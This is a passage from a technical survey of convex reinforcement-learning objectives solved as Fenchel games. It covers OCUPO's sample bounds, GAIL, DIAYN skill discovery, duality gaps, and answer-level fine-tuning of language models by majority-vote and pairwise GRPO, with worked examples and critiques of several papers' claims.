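When the agent reuses episodes, its current policy depends on the same data it uses to evaluate that policy, so the estimates have to be accurate for every policy the algorithm might produce. To keep this set manageable, the algorithm projects each new policy back onto a simple class, such as policies whose log-probabilities are linear in some features. The projection can add an error that does not go away with more data. Preparing the projection may also require one pass over all state-action pairs, although the amount of computation in each later round doesn't depend on the number of states.

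The third version covers linear MDPs, where P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · T(s′), with an unknown vector T(s′) for each next state s′. The agent can't store a vector for every state, so it keeps estimates only for states that appear in its data and uses zero for the rest.

The table gives the number of episodes up to constant and logarithmic factors, assuming m features of each kind. The counts for the versions that reuse data also assume log-linear policies. G bounds the entries of f's gradient, and L is f's smoothness constant.

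| Environment | Data | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | new in every round | H⁸m³(L + G)⁴/ε⁴ |
| Bilinear | reused | H⁴(m³ + Hm²)(G² + m²L²)/ε² |
| Linear | reused | H⁴(m³ + Hm²)(G² + m⁵L²)/ε² |

The two versions that reuse data have the same bound for an ordinary reward, where L is zero. For a curved goal, the L² term is m³ times larger in linear MDPs, or 1,000 times larger with ten features.

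None of these bounds contains S explicitly, but for entropy they depend on the number of states through L, as Hazan and colleagues' bound does. If the smoothing is weak enough to come within ε of the highest true entropy, L² is of order S²A²/ε², ignoring logarithms, and the bound for reused data grows to S²A²/ε⁴.

The theorems also require each entry of ∇f to depend on visits to only one or a few state-action pairs. Entropy and the squared distance between two occupancy measures meet this condition. The theorems as stated don't cover Abbeel and Ng's squared distance between feature expectations, because every visit can affect every reward, even though this objective depends on only a few averages and should be easier to estimate.

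### Assumptions, old and new

Lin and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of Barakat and colleagues, who also avoided listing all states, by approximating the occupancy measure with a chosen class of functions. The guarantees for Barakat and colleagues' method require this class to fit the visits of every policy the algorithm encounters, and the data to cover the environment suitably. A class of functions can easily fail to fit, since nothing makes it respect the conservation law. Lin and colleagues instead make their assumption about the transitions, and the simple formula for visits then holds for every policy. Their agent also explores by itself, so they don't need to assume that the data cover the environment.

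Huang and colleagues had studied exploration in a related model where only the features ψ are known, but their method had no computationally efficient way to search for the policy. Other methods for bilinear environments computed expected future values by summing over all states, or assumed an oracle that could do so. OCUPO estimates these values by regression on the next states it has observed.

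These results confirm much of what Zahavy and colleagues conjectured in 2021. Lin and colleagues credit Moreno and colleagues (2025) with the 1/ε² rate for tabular environments with unknown transitions. OCUPO extends this rate to linear and bilinear environments, apart from the projection error, and its bounds depend only logarithmically on δ. Both results assume episodes of fixed length, so they don't fix the proof for a single run.

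Zahavy and colleagues also conjectured that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be adapted to a known, changing reward. So far, there are proofs only for particular algorithms, and Cheung's example shows that adapting one to a single run takes more than replacing the reward at every step. Efficient exploration with neural networks is still an open problem, since Lin and colleagues' confidence bonuses depend on known, fixed features. They leave general function approximation and tasks without a fixed length to future work.

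## Learned reward players in imitation, skill discovery and language-model training

To compute the gradient of f, the reward player usually needs the agent's visit shares, which are hard to estimate when there are too many states to count. For some objectives, it needs only the ratio of two shares. A classifier that learns to tell two sets of samples apart also learns this ratio, so a neural network can act as the reward player without estimating either share.

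### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used such a classifier to imitate an expert. Their method, GAIL, trains a network called the discriminator. It receives a state-action pair and returns D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the agent and not from the expert. The discriminator maximises, and the agent minimises,

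Σ d(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ d_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)).

For a given d, the best discriminator is D = d/(d + d_E). With m = (d + d_E)/2, the expression then equals

KL(d, m) + KL(d_E, m) − 2 log 2.

The two divergences add up to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (most definitions halve it), which is zero only if the agent's visits match the expert's.

This is a Fenchel game with the cost vector λ = log D. The first sum is λ · d, and the second depends only on λ, so it is −f∗(λ). In the two-action example, suppose the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.5. Then D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.42 for action 1 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.63 for action 2. The rewards −log D are 0.88 and 0.47, so the agent learns to choose action 1 more often. Once the agent matches the expert, D is ½ for both actions and the rewards are equal.

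Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that explains an expert's behaviour. They proved that finding such a cost under a convex penalty ψ, then training an agent on it, yields an agent that minimises ψ∗(d − d_E) minus the entropy of its actions. With no penalty, the agent has to match the expert exactly. An infinite penalty on all costs outside a small class of linear functions gives the objectives of Abbeel and Ng or of Syed and Schapire. GAIL's penalty allows any negative cost. Without the entropy term, several policies could be equally good responses to the final cost. The term makes the best response unique, so the final cost is enough to recover the policy.

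Exact matching works badly with few recordings, because the agent must then avoid every pair that the recordings happen to miss. GAIL would have a similar problem if its discriminator could represent any function. The discriminator would memorise the recorded pairs and set D = 1 everywhere else, so an agent close to the expert would earn no more than one far away. GAIL therefore relies on the discriminator network giving similar outputs for similar pairs.

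Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes one gradient step to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. The agent updates its policy for the cost log D by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

GAIL's reward player is its discriminator, which trains on data from the latest policy but not from earlier ones. Zahavy and colleagues classify it as Follow the Leader, but Follow the Leader would use data from all past policies. GAIL is therefore closer to mirror descent on the policy.

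### GAIL's experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. One of the three baselines was behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from the state. The other two used TRPO with linear costs, one to match the expert's feature expectations and the other to minimise the largest shortfall in any feature. All methods used the same policy network, and all except cloning had the same amount of interaction with the environment. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks, using the smallest expert dataset for each.

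| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Largest shortfall | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

The two methods with linear costs did worse on Ant than a random policy, which scores −70. Ho and Ermon explain that matching an expert under a restricted class of costs doesn't ensure that the policy acts like the expert unless the class contains a cost that explains the expert's behaviour.

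On Reacher, a simple robot-arm task, cloning did better than GAIL. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, which is worse than the −43 from random actions. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. The paper also claims that GAIL beat every baseline on the three classic control tasks, but in its detailed results feature matching is slightly ahead in four of the twelve comparisons, by margins well within the noise. For the five tasks in the table, the averages appear to come from 50 episodes of a single trained policy, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

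GAIL needs few expert demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. On Humanoid, the smallest dataset contained about 4,000 expert state-action pairs, while the agent collected 75 million of its own. Ho and Ermon report that TRPO needed a comparable number to train the experts from the true cost function.

### One quantity to minimise or maximise

Zahavy and colleagues derive GAIL's reward from a more general quantity. Take several policies, numbered by z, and choose policy z with probability p(z). Let d_z be its state shares and m = Σ p(z)d_z their mean. The average divergence from the mean is

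F = Σ p(z) · KL(d_z, m).

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the agent in state s should believe that it is following policy z with probability p(z | s) = p(z)d_z(s)/m(s). The ratio d_z(s)/m(s) inside the divergence is therefore p(z | s)/p(z), and

F = Σ p(z) Σ d_z(s) · [log p(z | s) − log p(z)],

where the inner sum runs over the states. This is the mutual information between states and policies, which measures how much the state reveals about the policy.

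To find the reward, differentiate F with respect to d_z(s). Changing d_z(s) also changes the mean, and so every other policy's divergence from it. Collecting all the terms gives

p(z) · [log(d_z(s)/m(s)) + 1 − Σ p(j)d_j(s)/m(s)],

where the sum runs over all policies j. The sum is 1 by the definition of m, which leaves p(z) · [log p(z | s) − log p(z)]. Zahavy and colleagues note that they left out the other policies' terms in an earlier version of the paper, which led to a correction term that should not have been there.

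For GAIL, there are two policies with probability ½ each, the agent's and the expert's, and the expert's is fixed. Replace states with state-action pairs, and p(z | s) becomes D when z is the agent. F is half the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it, and its gradient is ½(log D + log 2). The constants don't affect which policy is best, so the cost is log D. (The paper's summary table instead lists GAIL's objective as KL(d, d_E). With an ideal discriminator, that objective would lead to the cost log D − log(1 − D).)

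F is convex in all the occupancy measures together because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is jointly convex. Minimising F is therefore a convex MDP, but an algorithm for learning diverse skills maximises F, which is not a convex MDP.

### Learning diverse skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted an agent to learn useful behaviours before it has a task. Their method, DIAYN, trains one policy network that receives a skill number z as an extra input. At the start of each episode it draws z at random and keeps it until the end. A discriminator q(z | s) predicts the skill from the state, and the agent's reward is

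log q(z | s) − log p(z).

The agent gets more reward in states that make its skill easier to identify. The policy player is soft actor-critic, with a weight of 0.1 on the entropy of its actions. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive wherever the discriminator does better than chance, without changing how the skills compare. Otherwise the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

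In both GAIL and DIAYN, the discriminator learns to identify the policy. The agent tries to make this harder in GAIL and easier in DIAYN. Suppose two skills in the three-room corridor go left 60% and 40% of the time. The first skill earns log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18 in Left and log(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22 in Right, so its best response is "always left". The second skill's best response is "always right". If the rewards had the opposite signs, each skill would copy the other's preference.

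Since F is convex, it has a maximum at a corner, so without the entropy bonus some set of deterministic skills is always optimal and no mixture is needed. In the corridor, the best pair is "always left" and "always right". Both skills visit Middle, where the reward is zero, and earn log 2 in the end rooms, so F is 0.474 · 0.693 ≈ 0.33.

Eysenbach and colleagues write that their game is cooperative and so avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training. If the players take turns and each improves its choice exactly, the shared objective can't fall. But the game can get stuck at a poor outcome. Suppose three skills each choose one of three rooms. Skills 1 and 2 choose room A, skill 3 chooses room B, and the discriminator assigns equal probabilities in room C, where it has no data. Skills 1 and 2 each earn log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 in A and would earn 0 in C, so they stay. F is 0.64, but it would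 be log 3 ≈ 1.10 if each skill had its own room. Every saddle point of a convex MDP's zero-sum game solves the problem, but in a cooperative game each player's choice may be the best response to the other's even when a much better outcome exists. The entropy bonus helps by making the skills visit C occasionally, which gives the discriminator data there.

The paper also claims that in a grid world the unique optimum divides the states evenly between the skills, and each skill covers its part uniformly. The appendix proves only that such a division is optimal without the entropy bonus and close to optimal with it. Without the bonus the optimum isn't unique, since two skills that stay in opposite corners of the grid are just as easy to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves warn that skills can be distinguishable without being very different.

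DIAYN nevertheless found varied behaviour in simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Averaged over five runs, the robots learned benchmark tasks faster when they started from the best skill than from a random network, but this comparison excludes the experience used to learn the skills. In two harder tasks, jumping hurdles and visiting a series of waypoints, a second controller that chose among the skills outperformed several standard methods.

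*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DIAYN for steering skills away from states that other skills visit, and suggests adding an external reward or a curiosity bonus, or giving the skill input more structure. DIAYN's skills can still share some states. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, all skills started in a hallway and learned to leave it together, because they could then separate in a large room.

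### What the game gives when f is not convex

The conjugate f∗ is convex even if f isn't, so, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, the two players can play the same game for any f. But when f isn't convex, applying the conjugate twice gives, instead of f, the largest convex, lower semicontinuous function that never exceeds f, written f∗∗. The average of the policy player's choices then approaches a minimiser of f∗∗, and that minimiser may be a poor choice for f.

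The game still brackets the minimum. Let d̄ and λ̄ be the averages of the two players' choices. Then

the smallest value, over d in K, of g(d, λ̄) ≤ the minimum of f over K ≤ f(d̄).

The upper bound holds because d̄ is achievable. The lower bound comes from the swapped game. It follows from the definition of the conjugate alone, so f doesn't need to be convex. If the reinforcement-learning algorithm only finds a policy within ε of the best, one has to subtract ε from the lower bound.

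Zahavy and colleagues instead give g(d̄, λ̄) as the lower bound. This value can exceed the minimum by as much as the sum of the two players' average regrets, so it is guaranteed to be a lower bound only once the regrets have vanished. It fails even for a convex f in the seven-round example with a target of 0.7. After four rounds, the average cost of action 1 is 0.0167 and its average share is 0.75. The payment g(d̄, λ̄) is then 0.0014, which is above the minimum of f, zero. The best response to the average cost gives a valid lower bound of −0.024.

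The two bounds may never converge to the same value. In DIAYN's problem for two skills in the corridor, f = −F and its minimum is −0.33. If f∗ takes its maximum over all pairs of distributions on the three rooms, even those no policy can achieve, the best lower bound is −0.66. The difference between these two values is called a duality gap. It arises here because each skill must spend 0.526 of its time in Middle, where the two skills are indistinguishable. Under f∗∗, most of one skill's time in Middle can be matched with the other skill's time in an end room, so the skills count as being in different rooms 94.7% of the time, which gives −0.947 · 0.693 ≈ −0.66.

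Restricting the maximum in f∗ to achievable visits would close this gap, but f∗(0) would then be minus the minimum of f over those visits, so evaluating the conjugate would be as hard as solving the original problem.

Averaging can also make a good solution worse. If the two skills swap ends after every round, each round has F = 0.33, but on average each skill goes left half the time and F is zero. When f is concave, as it is here, some round does at least as well as the averaged solution, so it makes sense to evaluate f for each round separately and keep the best one.

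### A game over a language model's final answers

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, use Fenchel duality to train language models. When such a model solves a maths problem x, it writes out its reasoning, called a trace y, and ends with an answer z. Many different traces lead to the same answer. If π(y | x) is the probability of a trace, the probability ν(z | x) of an answer is the sum over all traces that end in z. The objective, averaged over problems, is to minimise

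R(ν) + β · KL(π, π₀),

where R is a convex function of the answer probabilities, π₀ is the original model and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to it. Since ν is linear in π, the objective is convex in the table of trace probabilities. The difficulty is that the gradient of R needs ν, and nobody can list all the traces that lead to an answer.

The Fenchel identity replaces R(ν) with the largest value, over all cost vectors u, of u · ν − R∗(u). As in Tiapkin and colleagues' forecasting game, one can write u = −β log q for a probability distribution q over answers, which becomes the second player's choice. The payment is

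β · KL(π, π₀) − β · Σ ν(z) log q(z) − R∗(−β log q).

Apart from the penalty for deviating from π₀, the model's reward for a trace is β log q(z). This reward depends only on the answer, so computing it no longer requires a sum over traces.

For a fixed q, the model's best response makes each trace's probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · q(z). This changes how common each answer is but preserves the relative probabilities of traces that lead to the same answer. In practice, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) moves the model only a small step towards this distribution. It samples a group of traces for the same problem and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

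The best q for the current answers depends on R. If R is an ordinary expected reward r, the only usable q is proportional to e^(r/β), so the reward never changes. If R is the negative entropy, chosen to make answers diverse, the best q is proportional to ν^(−1/β). The reward is then −log ν(z) plus a constant, as with the forecaster. Mohri and colleagues note that this justifies an existing heuristic of rewarding a trace by the negative logarithm of its answer's frequency in the group.

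In a small group, the frequency is a rough estimate. For an answer with probability 0.01, the reward should be 4.6, but in a group of 32 it can't exceed log 32 ≈ 3.5. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up, looks for unbiased versions of these updates.

### Training towards a consensus

Mohri and colleagues' main application is training a model to improve itself without being given correct answers. If two phrasings of a question mean the same, the model should give the same distribution of answers to both. R is zero if the distributions agree and infinite otherwise, which is still convex. The ideal q is the geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. If the probabilities of two answers are 0.8 and 0.2 for one phrasing and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, q is 0.62 and 0.38. But the geometric mean is zero for any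 answer missing from one of the samples, so when the samples are small it can be zero for every answer.

The Coherence-GRPO algorithm uses a majority vote instead. It pools the sampled answers to both phrasings and gives a reward of 1 to every trace that ends in the most common answer and 0 to the others. For questions whose answers are hard to compare exactly, a second algorithm, Pairwise-GRPO, rewards each trace by its average similarity to the other traces in the pool.

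Both replacements make the problem non-convex. Let ν̄ be the average of the two answer distributions. The majority vote uses the gradient of the largest entry of ν̄ as the reward, so the model maximises a convex function, as DIAYN does. If similarity means exact equality, Pairwise-GRPO minimises the concave function 1 − Σ ν̄(z)², which Mohri and colleagues also suggest maximising as an alternative measure of diversity. Maximising diversity is a convex problem, but maximising consensus can have a separate local optimum for each answer. If a wrong answer starts out most common, both rewards favour it. The paper calls the majority vote a heuristic approximation.

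They trained three models of about three billion parameters each on GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions). One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote one paraphrase of each training question. Training took 3,200 steps, with β = 0.02 and 32 traces per phrasing, though Phi-3 had smaller groups. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly. A TriviaQA answer counts as correct only if it is an exact match.

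| Model and test | Before | Majority vote | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, TriviaQA | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

On the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the 95% confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap for any improvement except Llama's with the majority vote. On TriviaQA, the vote made little difference, probably because correct answers often differ in wording. Some of the pairwise gain there may come from more uniform wording. For Phi-3, exact matches rose by 13.5 points, but a score that gives partial credit for shared words rose by only 7.8.

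The paper compares its trained models only with the untrained ones. A majority vote over answers to a single phrasing might have helped just as much, so the results don't show how much the paraphrases or the game contributed. A separate synthetic test mapped 10,000 traces to ten answers and varied the difficulty at random. GRPO reached full accuracy, while a simple policy-gradient method with one running average for all problems stayed near 80%. This shows the advantage of comparing traces for the same problem, which GRPO does with or without a second player. The paper has no experiments on diversity or on its version for safety limits.

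### Which guarantees survive with neural networks

The sum of the two players' regrets bounds the error however the players represent their choices. This includes networks, provided that the policy player's regret is measured against all policies and the reward player's against all cost vectors. But nobody has a general bound on these regrets for deep networks, and GAIL returns the latest network instead of the average.

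Other results need more than low regret. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that swapping the order of play in GAIL's derivation is valid if the reward player may choose any cost function. The functions that a given network can represent usually don't form a convex set, so the minimax theorem no longer applies when the reward player is restricted to them. Eysenbach and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for DIAYN beyond small grids, but they report that different random seeds had little effect on the skills.

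An imperfect discriminator does less harm in DIAYN than in GAIL. Any discriminator gives a lower bound on the true F in DIAYN, and on the true divergence from the expert in GAIL. DIAYN maximises this bound, so its skills are at least as distinguishable as the discriminator's expected score implies. But GAIL minimises the bound, so an agent can get a low value with a weak discriminator while still behaving quite differently from the expert.

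For the answer-level game, Mohri and colleagues claim that alternating exact best responses always converges if the objective is strictly convex in one player's choice and strictly concave in the other's. The theorem they cite covers two sets of variables chosen to minimize the same function, but in this game one player minimizes and the other maximizes. The claim fails for their own diversity objective. Suppose there are two answers, the original model gives the first with probability 0.6, and β = 0.5. The solution gives the first answer probability 0.53, but successive best responses give it 0.40, 0.77, 0.12 and 0.99. In this example the method converges only if β is above 1. Smaller policy steps dampen the swings, as they do for mirror descent in the corridor.

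Their result on approximate solutions also needs a correction. It requires only that the payoff at a pair (π, q) be close to the game's value, but a bad π can meet this condition if q is a poor reply to it. The payoff must be close to the game's value when q is the best reply to π.

In a second method they mention, both players use low-regret updates and the average error shrinks like 1/√N. If the cost vectors are bounded, this error bound follows from the same proof as for convex MDPs. The guarantee applies to a table of trace probabilities and to the average of the models from all rounds. Averaging the networks' weights does not generally average their trace probabilities, so using the guarantee would require storing every model and drawing one at random for each question.
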